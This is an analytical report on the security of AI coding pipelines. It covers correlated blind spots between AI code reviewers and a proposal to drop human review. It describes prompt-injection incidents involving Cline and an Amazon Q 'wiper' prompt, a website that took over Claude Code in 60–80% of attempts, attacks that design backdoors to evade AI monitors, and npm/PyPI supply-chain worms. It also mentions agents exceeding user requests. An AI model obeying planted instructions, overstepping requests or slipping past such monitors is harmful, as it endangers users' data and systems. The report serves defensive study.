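A reviewer that wrongly blocked 5% of the 9,900 sound changes would also raise 495 false alarms a day, while correctly blocking 80 flawed changes. The company could reduce false alarms by blocking a change only when both reviewers object, but a second reviewer catches more flaws only if it can block a change on its own. If both had to object, a flaw would pass whenever either reviewer missed it. If each missed 20% of flaws and their errors were independent, 36 flawed changes a day would get through, compared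 with 20 for a single reviewer.

Belozerov and colleagues published each model's result for every flaw, which allows a rough estimate of r. GPT-5 missed 12 of the 56 flaws and Claude Opus 4.1 missed 11. Independent misses would have overlapped on about two flaws, but the models shared seven, so r is about 0.5. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 shared eight, for an r of about 0.7. The two OpenAI models also had an r of about 0.7, so choosing a model from another company did not clearly help. All three models missed the same six flaws.

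These estimates are uncertain because the sample is small and some of the shared misses may be near-copies of one flaw. Similar training probably explains only part of the correlation, because reviewers also tend to miss the same flaws when some are harder to find than others. Suppose two unrelated reviewers each miss 5% of easy flaws and 80% of hard ones, and a fifth of all flaws are hard. Each reviewer misses 20% of flaws overall, but 13% of flaws get past both, which corresponds to an r of nearly 0.6.

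Companies can try to lower r in several ways. The easiest is to run the reviewer in a separate context, without access to the coding agent's conversation, as Claude Code's team does. This keeps the reviewer from adopting the coding agent's mistaken assumptions, but it doesn't fix any weakness that comes from the model's training.

Even so, running the same reviewer twice can turn up new problems. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model had 52.2% of their combined findings in common. That overlap does not give a value for r, however, because it leaves out the flaws that both reviews missed.

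Using a different model to review code should avoid errors peculiar to one product, but different models also share many errors. The same paper cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Most of these tests were multiple-choice, so some agreement would happen by chance. The analysis also found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were more strongly correlated. If that holds for code review, better models will miss fewer flaws but will be less useful as checks on each other.

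Deterministic scanners, which apply fixed rules and give the same result each time, are the most likely to give a low r because they work differently from AI models. They can trace user input through a program to a dangerous operation, but they are poor at detecting missing checks. AI models seem to have the opposite pattern. According to an article on the developer site DZone, Claude Code had a true positive rate of 22% for a kind of missing authorisation check, but only 5% for SQL injection, in which user input changes a database command. Both rates are low, so the main benefit of combining the tools is that they cover different kinds of flaws.

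In Belozerov and colleagues' test, scanners had flagged all six of the flaws that the three models missed. The test included only flaws that scanners had found, so it cannot show how often models catch flaws that scanners miss. A person also had to sort through the scanners' 141 alerts to confirm 56 flaws.

An AI model can do some of that sorting and repair. Dolcetti et al. (2026) found that models were very poor at detecting errors and safety problems in generated code but much better at fixing them when given failed tests or a list of possible vulnerabilities. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) takes a similar approach to reviewing programs in COBOL, an old business language. AI reviewers struggled with problems that depended on several lines far apart in the code, so the researchers gave them hints from an automated analysis to make them look again. Such hints improve the AI reviewer, but they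 don't cover flaws the scanner overlooks. To keep the benefit of two separate checks, a company should let the scanner block a merge even if the AI reviewer approves it.

Tests and written specifications give the reviewer something to check the code against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that without a specification, an AI reviewer can check only whether the code is consistent with itself, not whether it matches what its author was supposed to build. If the agent that wrote the code also writes the specification or the tests, they may repeat its misunderstandings.

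### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus accepts that AI reviewers can share blind spots with the agents that write the code, but he argues that requiring a human reviewer is worse. The first of his three arguments is that human review of agents' code gives no real assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that are plausible and consistent but contain subtle errors, which a person reading the changed lines is unlikely to notice without running the tests or tracing data through the program. Careful review takes so much effort that people approve changes by reflex.

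The second part is that people cannot keep up. If agents produce more changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, the queue grows and each review gets less time. The third is that human review takes up developers' time and delays changes. Monperrus cites research at Google in which developers spent 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and adds that waiting for a review often delays a change by more than a day. He argues that as AI reviewers find more of the flaws, the few that only a person would catch no longer justify this time and delay. He would therefore have an independent agent review routine changes, including bug fixes and updates to outside packages.

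His exceptions are substantial. Besides regulated code, people would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture, cases where an agent reports that it is unsure, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. In practice, his proposal is close to selective AI approval and also depends on sorting changes correctly.

Monperrus overstates what review agents can do. He relies partly on SWE-bench, a test in which the best agents resolve more than 80% of real software issues. But agents in that test are given a written report of the problem, while a reviewer has to notice it unprompted. On CR-Bench-v2, which Pereira and colleagues built from SWE-bench issues, the strongest reviewers found only about a third of the bugs. Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but the models in the ARES study sometimes gave different results on the same code.

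His claim about people is better supported. He cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that code reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", where "bugs" meant deep errors of logic. They studied people reviewing other people's code, before coding agents existed. None of the studies described here gave people and review agents the same flawed pull requests, which a fair test would require.

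The largest recent experiment on human approval tested how people respond to an agent's requests to act, rather than how they review code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Claude Code asked them to approve individual actions, such as running a command. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

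The testers also stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits Monperrus's prediction that review becomes a formality when people have to approve a large number of requests.

The study is weaker evidence about code review, because a request to run a command interrupts other work and invites a quick answer, whereas reviewing a pull request is a task in its own right. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default for many customers. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

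Anthropic's figures also show that an independent reviewer is not necessarily useful. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and people stopped only six of those. The correlation between the two sets of misses was less than 0.1, far lower than the correlation between the AI models in Belozerov and colleagues' test, but people missed so many commands that their independence made little difference. A person adds protection only when they have the time and information to find what the machine missed. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

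Data from real pull requests partly support Monperrus. In Siddiq and colleagues' sample, the agents' non-security changes closed after a median of about seven minutes, and Codex's security changes after about four. Few people could examine a complicated change in that time, although many of these changes were small. Security changes from the other agents often took hours and drew questions and requests for corrections. So people do not approve everything automatically, and they seem to spend more effort where more is at stake.

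### Flaws hidden on purpose

The detection rates above are for accidental flaws, which are not designed to evade the reviewer. An attacker can look for a flaw that the reviewer is bad at finding. Commercial review agents make this easier, because an attacker may be able to buy the same product and test what it misses before submitting anything. The average miss rate may therefore be a poor guide to the attacker's chance of success, since a reviewer that catches 80% of accidental flaws could miss a particular hidden flaw almost every time.

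The formula for two reviewers is also too optimistic against an attacker. It assumes that flaws arise without regard to who will review them, but an attacker picks one that every reviewer misses. Adding a different model or a scanner still makes the attack harder, because the same change has to get past all of them. This helps less if the attacker knows exactly which tools the company uses and how it configures them.

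The number of missed flaws also matters less when an attacker plants a backdoor. If the invented company cut the accidental flaws it misses from twelve a day to four, outsiders would have far fewer weaknesses to discover, and many of those would never do any harm. An attacker who has planted a backdoor needs only one change to get through and already knows how to use it.

Tests with deliberate attacks are therefore more informative than benchmarks of ordinary bugs. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran such a test for Anthropic on the classifier that approves agents' actions, inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original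 had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to new attacks, but these were not designed to evade the improved version, as a determined attacker's would be. The test also covered agents' actions, so it did not measure how often AI reviewers miss backdoors hidden in pull requests.

Attackers can also deceive human reviewers, for example by burying a harmful line in a long change or sending it when the reviewer is busy. But it is harder to rehearse an attack on a particular colleague than on a commercial AI reviewer, and a colleague may ask why anyone wanted the change. Monperrus's evidence that people miss bugs also doesn't undermine separation of duties, which requires a second person to approve a change. That protection is weak, however, if the second person approves without thinking, as most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

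## Attackers' instructions hidden in what the agents read

An attacker can write a backdoor and hope the review agent misses it, or plant instructions where one of the company's agents will read them, to make that agent write the bad code or give away a credential.

### Why models cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the user's request and any outside text end up in one sequence of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), and that a model cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

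Developers can train a model to be suspicious of outside text, or label that text as data. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but they still depend on the model's judgment, and an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

Coding agents face a further difficulty because outside text often contains instructions they should follow. A bug report describes what to fix, and a package's documentation explains how to install it. An agent that ignored all such instructions could not do its job.

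Outsiders can write much of what a pipeline's agents read. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends treating everything an agent reads in a repository as untrusted.

| What agents read | Who outside the company can write it |
|---|---|
| Issues (bug reports and requests) | On a public repository, usually anyone with an account; elsewhere, customers whose complaints an employee copies in |
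| Pull request titles, descriptions and code | Anyone who can propose a change |
| Review comments | Anyone who can comment on a pull request |
| Documentation and web pages | The owners of outside packages and websites |
| Error messages and logs | Anyone whose input the program records |
| Release notes | Whoever controls an outside package |

Agents also read instruction files in the repository, which tell them how to work on the project. OWASP warns that a malicious change to one of these files influences every later task, and recommends requiring explicit approval for any edit.

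### The combination that makes hidden text dangerous

Planted text does little harm if the agent that reads it cannot access anything valuable. Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on his idea and extends it from stealing data to making changes. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in a single session:

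- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta requires that an agent that needs all three not work on its own, but have a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". In a software pipeline, the danger is therefore an agent that reads text an outsider could have written, holds secrets or write access, and acts without approval. Removing any one of these limits the harm but leaves some risk.

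| What the company takes away | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | A stranger's bug report never reaches the agent | An employee may paste in the stranger's words, or a trusted package may turn malicious |
| Secrets and write access | A misled agent cannot steal a credential or alter the code | The agent may write a false summary that another agent acts on |
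| Freedom to act without approval | A person can reject the harmful action | The person may approve it without reading it |

A pipeline that runs without human approval has to restrict what its agents read or what they can reach. In Meta's example of a fast internal coding agent, the agent can change production systems, but filters limit what it reads according to who wrote the material. Meta allows that an AI system could do the approving in future, but it describes this as a subject for research and still prefers human approval and conventional software controls.

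The rule applies to one agent's session, so a chain of agents can be unsafe even if each agent follows it. For example, a sorting agent without write access might read a stranger's issue and pass a summary to a coding agent that has write access but never reads outside text directly. If the summary includes the stranger's instruction, the chain as a whole has all three properties.

### The Cline release

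The developers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, accidentally created this kind of combination on 21 December 2025, when they set up a Claude-based agent to sort issues in the tool's public GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the agent could also run commands on its host machine, so a malicious issue title could make it run an attacker's code.

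The agent had permission to read the code and write to issues, but not to change the code. However, its job shared a cache (stored files that make later jobs faster) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could use the cache to take over the nightly job and steal its publishing tokens.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection* (2026), he describes three more attempts to reach Cline, none of which got a useful answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the agent and started replacing its credentials.

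Cline then tried to cancel the exposed token for npm, the public registry that distributes its command-line tool, but deleted the wrong one. The registry's management page showed no active tokens, so the replacement appeared complete. Khan forwarded a message from an anonymous person who claimed to have working credentials, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. It was available for about eight hours. The news aggregator Particle.news reports roughly 4,000 downloads, though fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages. Installing the tool also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users had not asked for. Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (quoted in The Hacker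 News, 2026).

The damage could have been far worse, because Khan found that the tokens for nightly versions could also publish the main product. Cline had recently reached five million installs, and an attacker with those tokens could have sent malware to developers whose machines held passwords and source code. Cline had replaced the tokens for its code editor extension on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised versions of that product.

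Nobody has shown publicly that the thief got the npm token through the sorting agent. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February and considers the agent the most obvious route, but he could not confirm it.

Human review of code changes would not have stopped the release, because the attacker never had to merge anything. Rizwan reports that Cline's repository contained no unauthorised changes. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the stolen token could publish directly to npm. A company can therefore require human review of every merge and still be exposed if an agent elsewhere in the pipeline can access a publishing credential.

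Cline removed its AI sorting system and stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced long-lived npm tokens with a method that verifies the publishing job's identity and links each release to the code it came from. After replacing a credential, Cline now checks that the old one no longer works.

### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an attacker put a malicious instruction into an official release of Amazon Q, AWS's AI coding assistant. The instruction was a prompt injection, but the attacker got it into the release through an ordinary weakness in the build system.

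AWS's build service, CodeBuild, automatically built pull requests that outsiders sent to the public repository for the Q extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Building a pull request can run code that its author wrote. AWS (2025) confirmed that the attacker used such a build to steal the token that connected CodeBuild to GitHub.

The token had more rights than it needed. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used it to add malicious code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. The limits on the token and on who could trigger a build had failed, and no later control stopped the code from reaching users.

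The text added to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code told an AI agent to erase users' files and cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the person claiming responsibility wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater". SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) dates the first pull request to 13 July and the release to 17 July. The extension had more than 964,000 installs in total, but AWS's bulletin gives no install figure for version 1.84.0.

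The attack failed because of an error in the attacker's code. AWS says the error kept the code from executing, but the cloud security company Wiz says in *CodeBreach* that the code did run on users' machines and failed because of a typo. AWS found no changes to customers' systems. The failure is little evidence of how well AWS's defences work, since a more careful attacker would not have made the same error.

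AWS revoked the token, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. It also strengthened CodeBuild and advised customers not to build untrusted contributors' pull requests automatically, because a build can access everything in its environment. Wiz later found another weakness in how AWS's own repositories used CodeBuild. AWS (2026) then replaced credentials, checked all its open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the weakness.

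### When the reviewer is also an agent

In the earlier login example, a customer's complaint reaches the coding agent first. The agent may quote the complaint in its pull request, where the review agent may read it to check that the change solves the customer's problem. The same hidden instructions could therefore lead the coding agent to add a weakness and the review agent to accept it.

The formula for two reviewers' shared misses also applies to planted text. Suppose such a text misleads the coding agent and the review agent in 5% of attempts each. If these failures are independent, it misleads both in 0.25% of attempts. With a correlation of 0.5, it misleads both in about 2.6%. A high correlation is plausible when both agents run on the same model and read the same words.

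A person who reads the complaint may also be deceived, but does not share the model's particular weaknesses. A person may find an instruction addressed to an AI system suspicious if it is visible. However, OWASP warns that some characters are invisible on screen but still reach the model.

OWASP recommends treating one agent's output as untrusted when another agent receives it, and says AI approval should not replace human review. A company that replaces human review anyway can show the review agent less of the attacker's text by giving it the changed code and a specification written by an employee, but not the complaint or the coding agent's explanation. This does not remove the risk, because the review agent still has to read the code, which can also contain planted text.

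### Screening what agents read and do

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes how auto mode uses AI to screen both the text an agent reads and the actions it takes. A scanner checks files, web pages and command output before the agent sees them. If something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the scanner adds a warning but still passes the text on.

A classifier then judges the agent's proposed actions, a design Anthropic published several months before it reported the study of 1,053 paid testers. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the material the agent has read or the agent's explanations. This keeps an attacker's text from reaching the classifier directly and prevents a misled agent from arguing for approval. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to a strange address and the agent tries to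 follow them, the classifier sees only that the agent is about to send the passwords and that the user never asked for this.

The classifier starts with a quick check designed to block too much. If that check flags something, the model reasons through the case and makes a final decision. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for the full process.

| Error | Test cases | Quick check alone | Full process |
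|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous action allowed when the agent exceeded its user's request | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempt to send out data allowed | 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full process interrupts work far less often, but it lets through about three times as many attempts to send out data. The 17% figure rests on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also involved agents that were too eager to help, so they do not measure resistance to planted instructions.

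Auto mode's classifier also does not check edits to files inside the project, partly because developers can review those edits later. In an unattended pipeline, no developer reviews them. The classifier might stop a misled agent from sending out a password, but it would not examine a backdoor that the agent wrote into the login code, so the review agent would have to catch it.

Repeated blocks are less of a problem because after three in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person what to do, or shuts down if no one is there to ask.

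OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar feature for Codex. A separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer sees the results of the coding agent's earlier actions, which give it more context but can also contain an attacker's text. OpenAI says the feature is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex with 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, and 19.03% when Codex had full access.

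If n independent attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 0.4% for 720 attempts. But these 720 attempts were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, and tries at the same scenario are not independent. Counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 4%, and even that applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

An attack designed for Claude Code succeeded much more often. In August 2026, the security researcher wunderwuzzi reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a malicious website could take over Claude Code in 60% to 80% of attempts when a user asked for a summary of the site. The sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the result shows that Trajectory's result of zero does not hold for attackers who study their target. Earlier that month, Willison had asked on his blog for more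 independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubted that any version of auto mode could protect against a malicious package whose instructions lead the agent to install another one.

Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. At 5.83% per attempt, twelve independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent. A series of odd bug reports might also alert someone, but only if a person or a monitoring system is watching.

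### Limiting what a misled agent can reach

Access limits still protect a system after the model has been fooled. The simplest is to keep secrets out of any job that an outsider can start. OWASP says review agents should not hold deployment keys, and AWS recommends removing write permissions from build credentials unless absolutely necessary. The Cline incident shows that this is not enough if jobs share other resources, because the sorting agent had no publishing token, but an attacker could reach one through its cache. Jobs that outsiders can start should run separately from release jobs and share no stored files with them.

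Restricting network access makes it harder to send stolen data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outgoing requests with fixed rules, so it does not depend on a model detecting the attack. But a list of approved sites does not stop the theft if an attacker can receive data through one of them. Willison describes an attack that made Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, send files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a similar problem, because its default list included a site where anyone could collect incoming data.

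Network limits also don't block bad code. They have to let a coding agent submit changes, so a backdoor can leave the sandbox in an ordinary pull request.

A company can use read-only agents to handle issues and pull requests from outsiders. Khan recommended removing the Cline sorting agent's ability to run commands and edit files, and Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only. A read-only agent's written output can still carry an attacker's instruction to the next agent, but a company can reduce this risk by limiting that output to a fixed list of labels, such as "login" or "payments".

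A company that wants to merge code without human review could instead have an employee read each report from outside the company and write the task in their own words for the agent with write access. This takes less time than reviewing code and keeps a stranger's exact words away from the coding agent. It would not protect against instructions hidden in the documentation, release notes and error messages that the agent reads while it works.

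## Poisoned packages, build tools and models

An outside package can harm a pipeline without misleading any of its agents, because the pipeline runs the package's code. An attacker who takes over a popular package can reach every company that installs the next release. Companies whose agents install updates without asking anyone are likely to be among the first affected.

### How an update reaches production

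A developer who adds one package usually gets many more, because that package depends on others, which have dependencies of their own. For example, many developers who relied on keyv, a small JavaScript package for storing data, had probably never heard of it. According to OpenNET's *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов*, keyv had about 154 million downloads a week in August 2026, and 1,703 other packages depended on it.

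Installing a package can also run its code immediately. Until recently, npm's install command automatically ran set-up scripts from every package in the dependency chain. GitHub, which runs npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). npm 12, released on 8 July 2026 according to Stephane Robert's blog, runs them only if the project has allowed them.

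That closes the fastest route, but attackers have others. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) describes a worm that hit npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, in September 2026. The worm activated only when someone ran the code. In November, malware in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the toolkit.

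In the login example, suppose the coding agent also updates a text-handling package. It installs the new release on its own machine to try the fix, and the CI/CD system installs it again to run the full tests. If the release is poisoned, its code may have run twice, with access to any secrets on those machines, before a reviewer sees the pull request. The reviewer can still keep the package out of production by rejecting the change, but that won't recover any secrets the code has already stolen.

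The reviewer may also have little reason to object. Poisoned packages often keep working normally, so the tests pass. The pull request shows a new version number and some changed lines in a lock file, but not the package's own code. An unattended pipeline could then deploy the package within minutes of its release.

Screening an agent's actions doesn't necessarily keep out poisoned packages. Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the default rules let the agent install packages already listed in a project's files. If the list doesn't give exact versions, the agent may install a poisoned release that is only minutes old.

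### Nx and the stolen publishing token

On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about 6 million installs a week. These versions stayed on npm for four hours. *S1ngularity*, the project's own account by Strumpflohner, describes an automated job that checked the titles of pull requests. The job ran with the project's rights, although any outsider could write a title. The attacker used the job's token, which could change the repository, to reach the publishing job and steal the npm token.

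The malware searched victims' computers for passwords and keys, and tried to use AI tools it found there, such as Claude and Gemini. It then posted what it found to public GitHub repositories. According to CNCF TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*, the attackers used stolen credentials to make at least 6,700 private repositories public.

Companies that waited a day before installing new releases, or pinned their installs to an exact earlier version, would have avoided the malware. Human code review at Nx did not prevent the attack. *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack* reports that the vulnerable job entered the repository on 21 August, even though every pull request already needed an owner's approval.

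Human review would have been more useful just before publication. Nx now requires manual approval for each release. Like Cline, it has also replaced its npm tokens with trusted publishing, which checks the identity of the publishing job, so an attacker cannot bypass that approval with a stolen token.

### Shai-Hulud, the worm that published itself

The Nx attacker had to steal one project's token. A few weeks later, a worm called Shai-Hulud automated the process. It stole credentials from people who installed an infected package and used their npm accounts to infect more packages.

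GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September 2025 and traced it to one maintainer's compromised account, according to The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after ‘Shai-Hulud’ supply chain compromise*. Two days later, Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike that were infected only briefly. By 23 September the total had passed 500, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

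A second wave of the Shai-Hulud attack on npm followed in November. BeyondMachines' *Massive npm supply chain attack dubbed Shai Hulud 2 actively exploiting packages* reports that it affected 492 to 1,000 packages, depending on the source, and compromised more than 350 maintainer accounts. In *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*, Hicks (2025) considered the public leak of secrets for GitHub, npm and cloud services the greatest danger.

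Pinned versions would have kept both waves out of a company's builds until someone changed the pin. A waiting period would have been less certain to work. BeyondMachines reports that the second wave began on 21 November and was detected on 24 November. If those dates are right, a 24-hour wait would have let in the earliest infected packages, and a three-day wait would barely have been enough.

The worm could spread without help because a stolen token was enough to publish. Requiring a person to approve each release would have interrupted its spread. Since May 2026, npm has offered this as an option called staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it with a second login factor. A company that gave an agent that second factor would lose most of the protection.

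### LiteLLM and the breached security scanner

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use many AI models through a single interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions of it to PyPI that contained code to steal passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner in its CI/CD pipeline. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* states the link as fact and attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that the attackers had compromised Trivy through the same kind of automated job that exposed Nx. A scanner with access to publishing credentials can be as dangerous as any other package.

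LiteLLM says the compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but Snyk says about three hours. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that researchers discovered the attack at 11:48, after the 40 minutes would have ended. Snyk puts LiteLLM's usual downloads at 3.4 million a day, which is about 94,000 in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. These figures are not counts of victims, because many downloads would have been of older, pinned versions.

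Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies. Other people could receive the malware without choosing to install LiteLLM, because some AI agent tools installed it as an unpinned dependency. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have protected them too.

Reviewing LiteLLM's code would not have helped, because the attackers uploaded the packages directly without changing the repository. If Trivy was the source, LiteLLM's best chance to stop the attack was to pin a clean copy of the scanner or keep its publishing credentials out of any job that ran the scanner.

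### Larger attacks in 2026

Later worms spread faster. On 19 May 2026, attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 npm packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*.

An attack on 4 August reached still more packages. In *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis from the security company StepSecurity, Likhith (2026) counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions infected in under four hours. The attacker had taken over the keyv maintainer's GitHub account and added a poisoned change directly to the main branch at 09:02 UTC. The project's own release process published it at 09:35, and the first infected package from another publisher appeared about three minutes later.

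*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the packages' combined installs in its title, but that figure measures their popularity rather than the damage the worm did. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in ten separate environments. The true total is probably far higher, because the team can see only part of the internet.

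ChainDrop also planted settings files meant to restart it when a developer opened an infected project in a code editor or started a Claude Code session. In the version Unit 42 examined, only the code editor settings worked. Removing the malicious package is therefore not enough to clean a repository, and a coding agent should not open the repository until someone has checked its settings files.

Attackers can also poison a build process without altering a package. In October 2026, two GitHub accounts added an automated job to hundreds of repositories they had permission to change. The job was disguised as a security audit but stole credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* reports that the security company Socket found the job's file in tens of thousands of repositories, some of them inactive for a decade. As of 9 October,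 Socket had not seen any malicious packages result from the thefts.

### How long to wait

Attackers try to spread a malicious release before anyone notices it, so even a short delay before installing new releases can prevent many infections. In November 2026, PyPI quarantined the first malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework 31 minutes after upload and the second after about eight, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. An infected release of a package for Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents, went undetected for about 11 minutes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026).

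| Malicious release | Time until detection or removal |
|---|---|
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | About 11 minutes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes, then about 8 minutes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes to 3 hours |
| keyv, August 2026 | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 hours |
| Shai-Hulud's second wave, November 2025 | Up to 3 days |
| DevGating, from September 2026 | More than two weeks for some packages |

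These examples include only attacks that were found, so they make waiting look more effective than it is. The DevGating campaign was harder to find because its malware stayed encrypted unless it was running inside a real project. Each wave also split the harmful code between two packages, so a scanner that tested only one detected nothing wrong. Some of the packages were still on PyPI on 2 December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers*. But each had at most a few hundred downloads, so the campaign was much smaller than ChainDrop.

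Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 malicious packages with names resembling popular tools, including Claude Code. On a developer's machine, the malware waited 48 to 96 hours before starting the main theft. In a CI/CD system it started at once, which would have left less time to respond.

A delay also works only if someone else examines the release in the meantime. Security companies' scanners often do this, but researchers discovered the LiteLLM attack because a fault in the malware crashed their computer. If everyone waited, attacks that scanners miss might take longer to discover.

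Since these attacks, more tools wait before adopting a new package release. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026, except for security updates, where a delay would leave a known flaw open. According to Robert, the package tool pnpm has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, while npm offers a delay but leaves it off by default. An unattended pipeline could also wait three days before taking routine updates and ask a person to approve urgent ones.

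### Pinned versions and private registries

A lock file can pin every package, including indirect dependencies, to an exact version and record a hash of each one, a fingerprint that changes if the contents change. This protects against a new malicious release, but only until someone updates the file. An agent assigned to keep packages current makes those updates itself.

A private registry lets a company control which packages an agent can install. The company keeps its own copies of approved packages, and its build machines can install only those. The company can also delay every new release by several days, and an agent can't skip the wait by editing a file in the repository. If another AI system approves packages for the registry, though, there is still no human review.

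Other limits reduce the damage if a bad package gets through. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends deleting build environments after each job, using credentials that expire within an hour, and blocking connections to unapproved addresses. These measures would not have contained every attack, because the Agent Framework malware also tried to request new cloud credentials, and ChainDrop could send stolen data through GitHub, which many build machines need to reach.

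### What a signature proves

Provenance is a signed record of the source code and build process behind a package. Many projects sign theirs through Sigstore, a public signing service. The build job proves its identity with a short-lived token, and Sigstore issues it a temporary certificate. The job then signs the record, which lists the repository, the build process and the package's hash, and adds an entry to a public log. Anyone can check that the package matches the record.

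SLSA's build levels describe how far to trust such a record. Level 1 requires only that the record exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs it, which makes it hard for an outsider to pass off a fake package as the real project's. Level 3 also isolates builds from each other and prevents them from accessing the signing keys.

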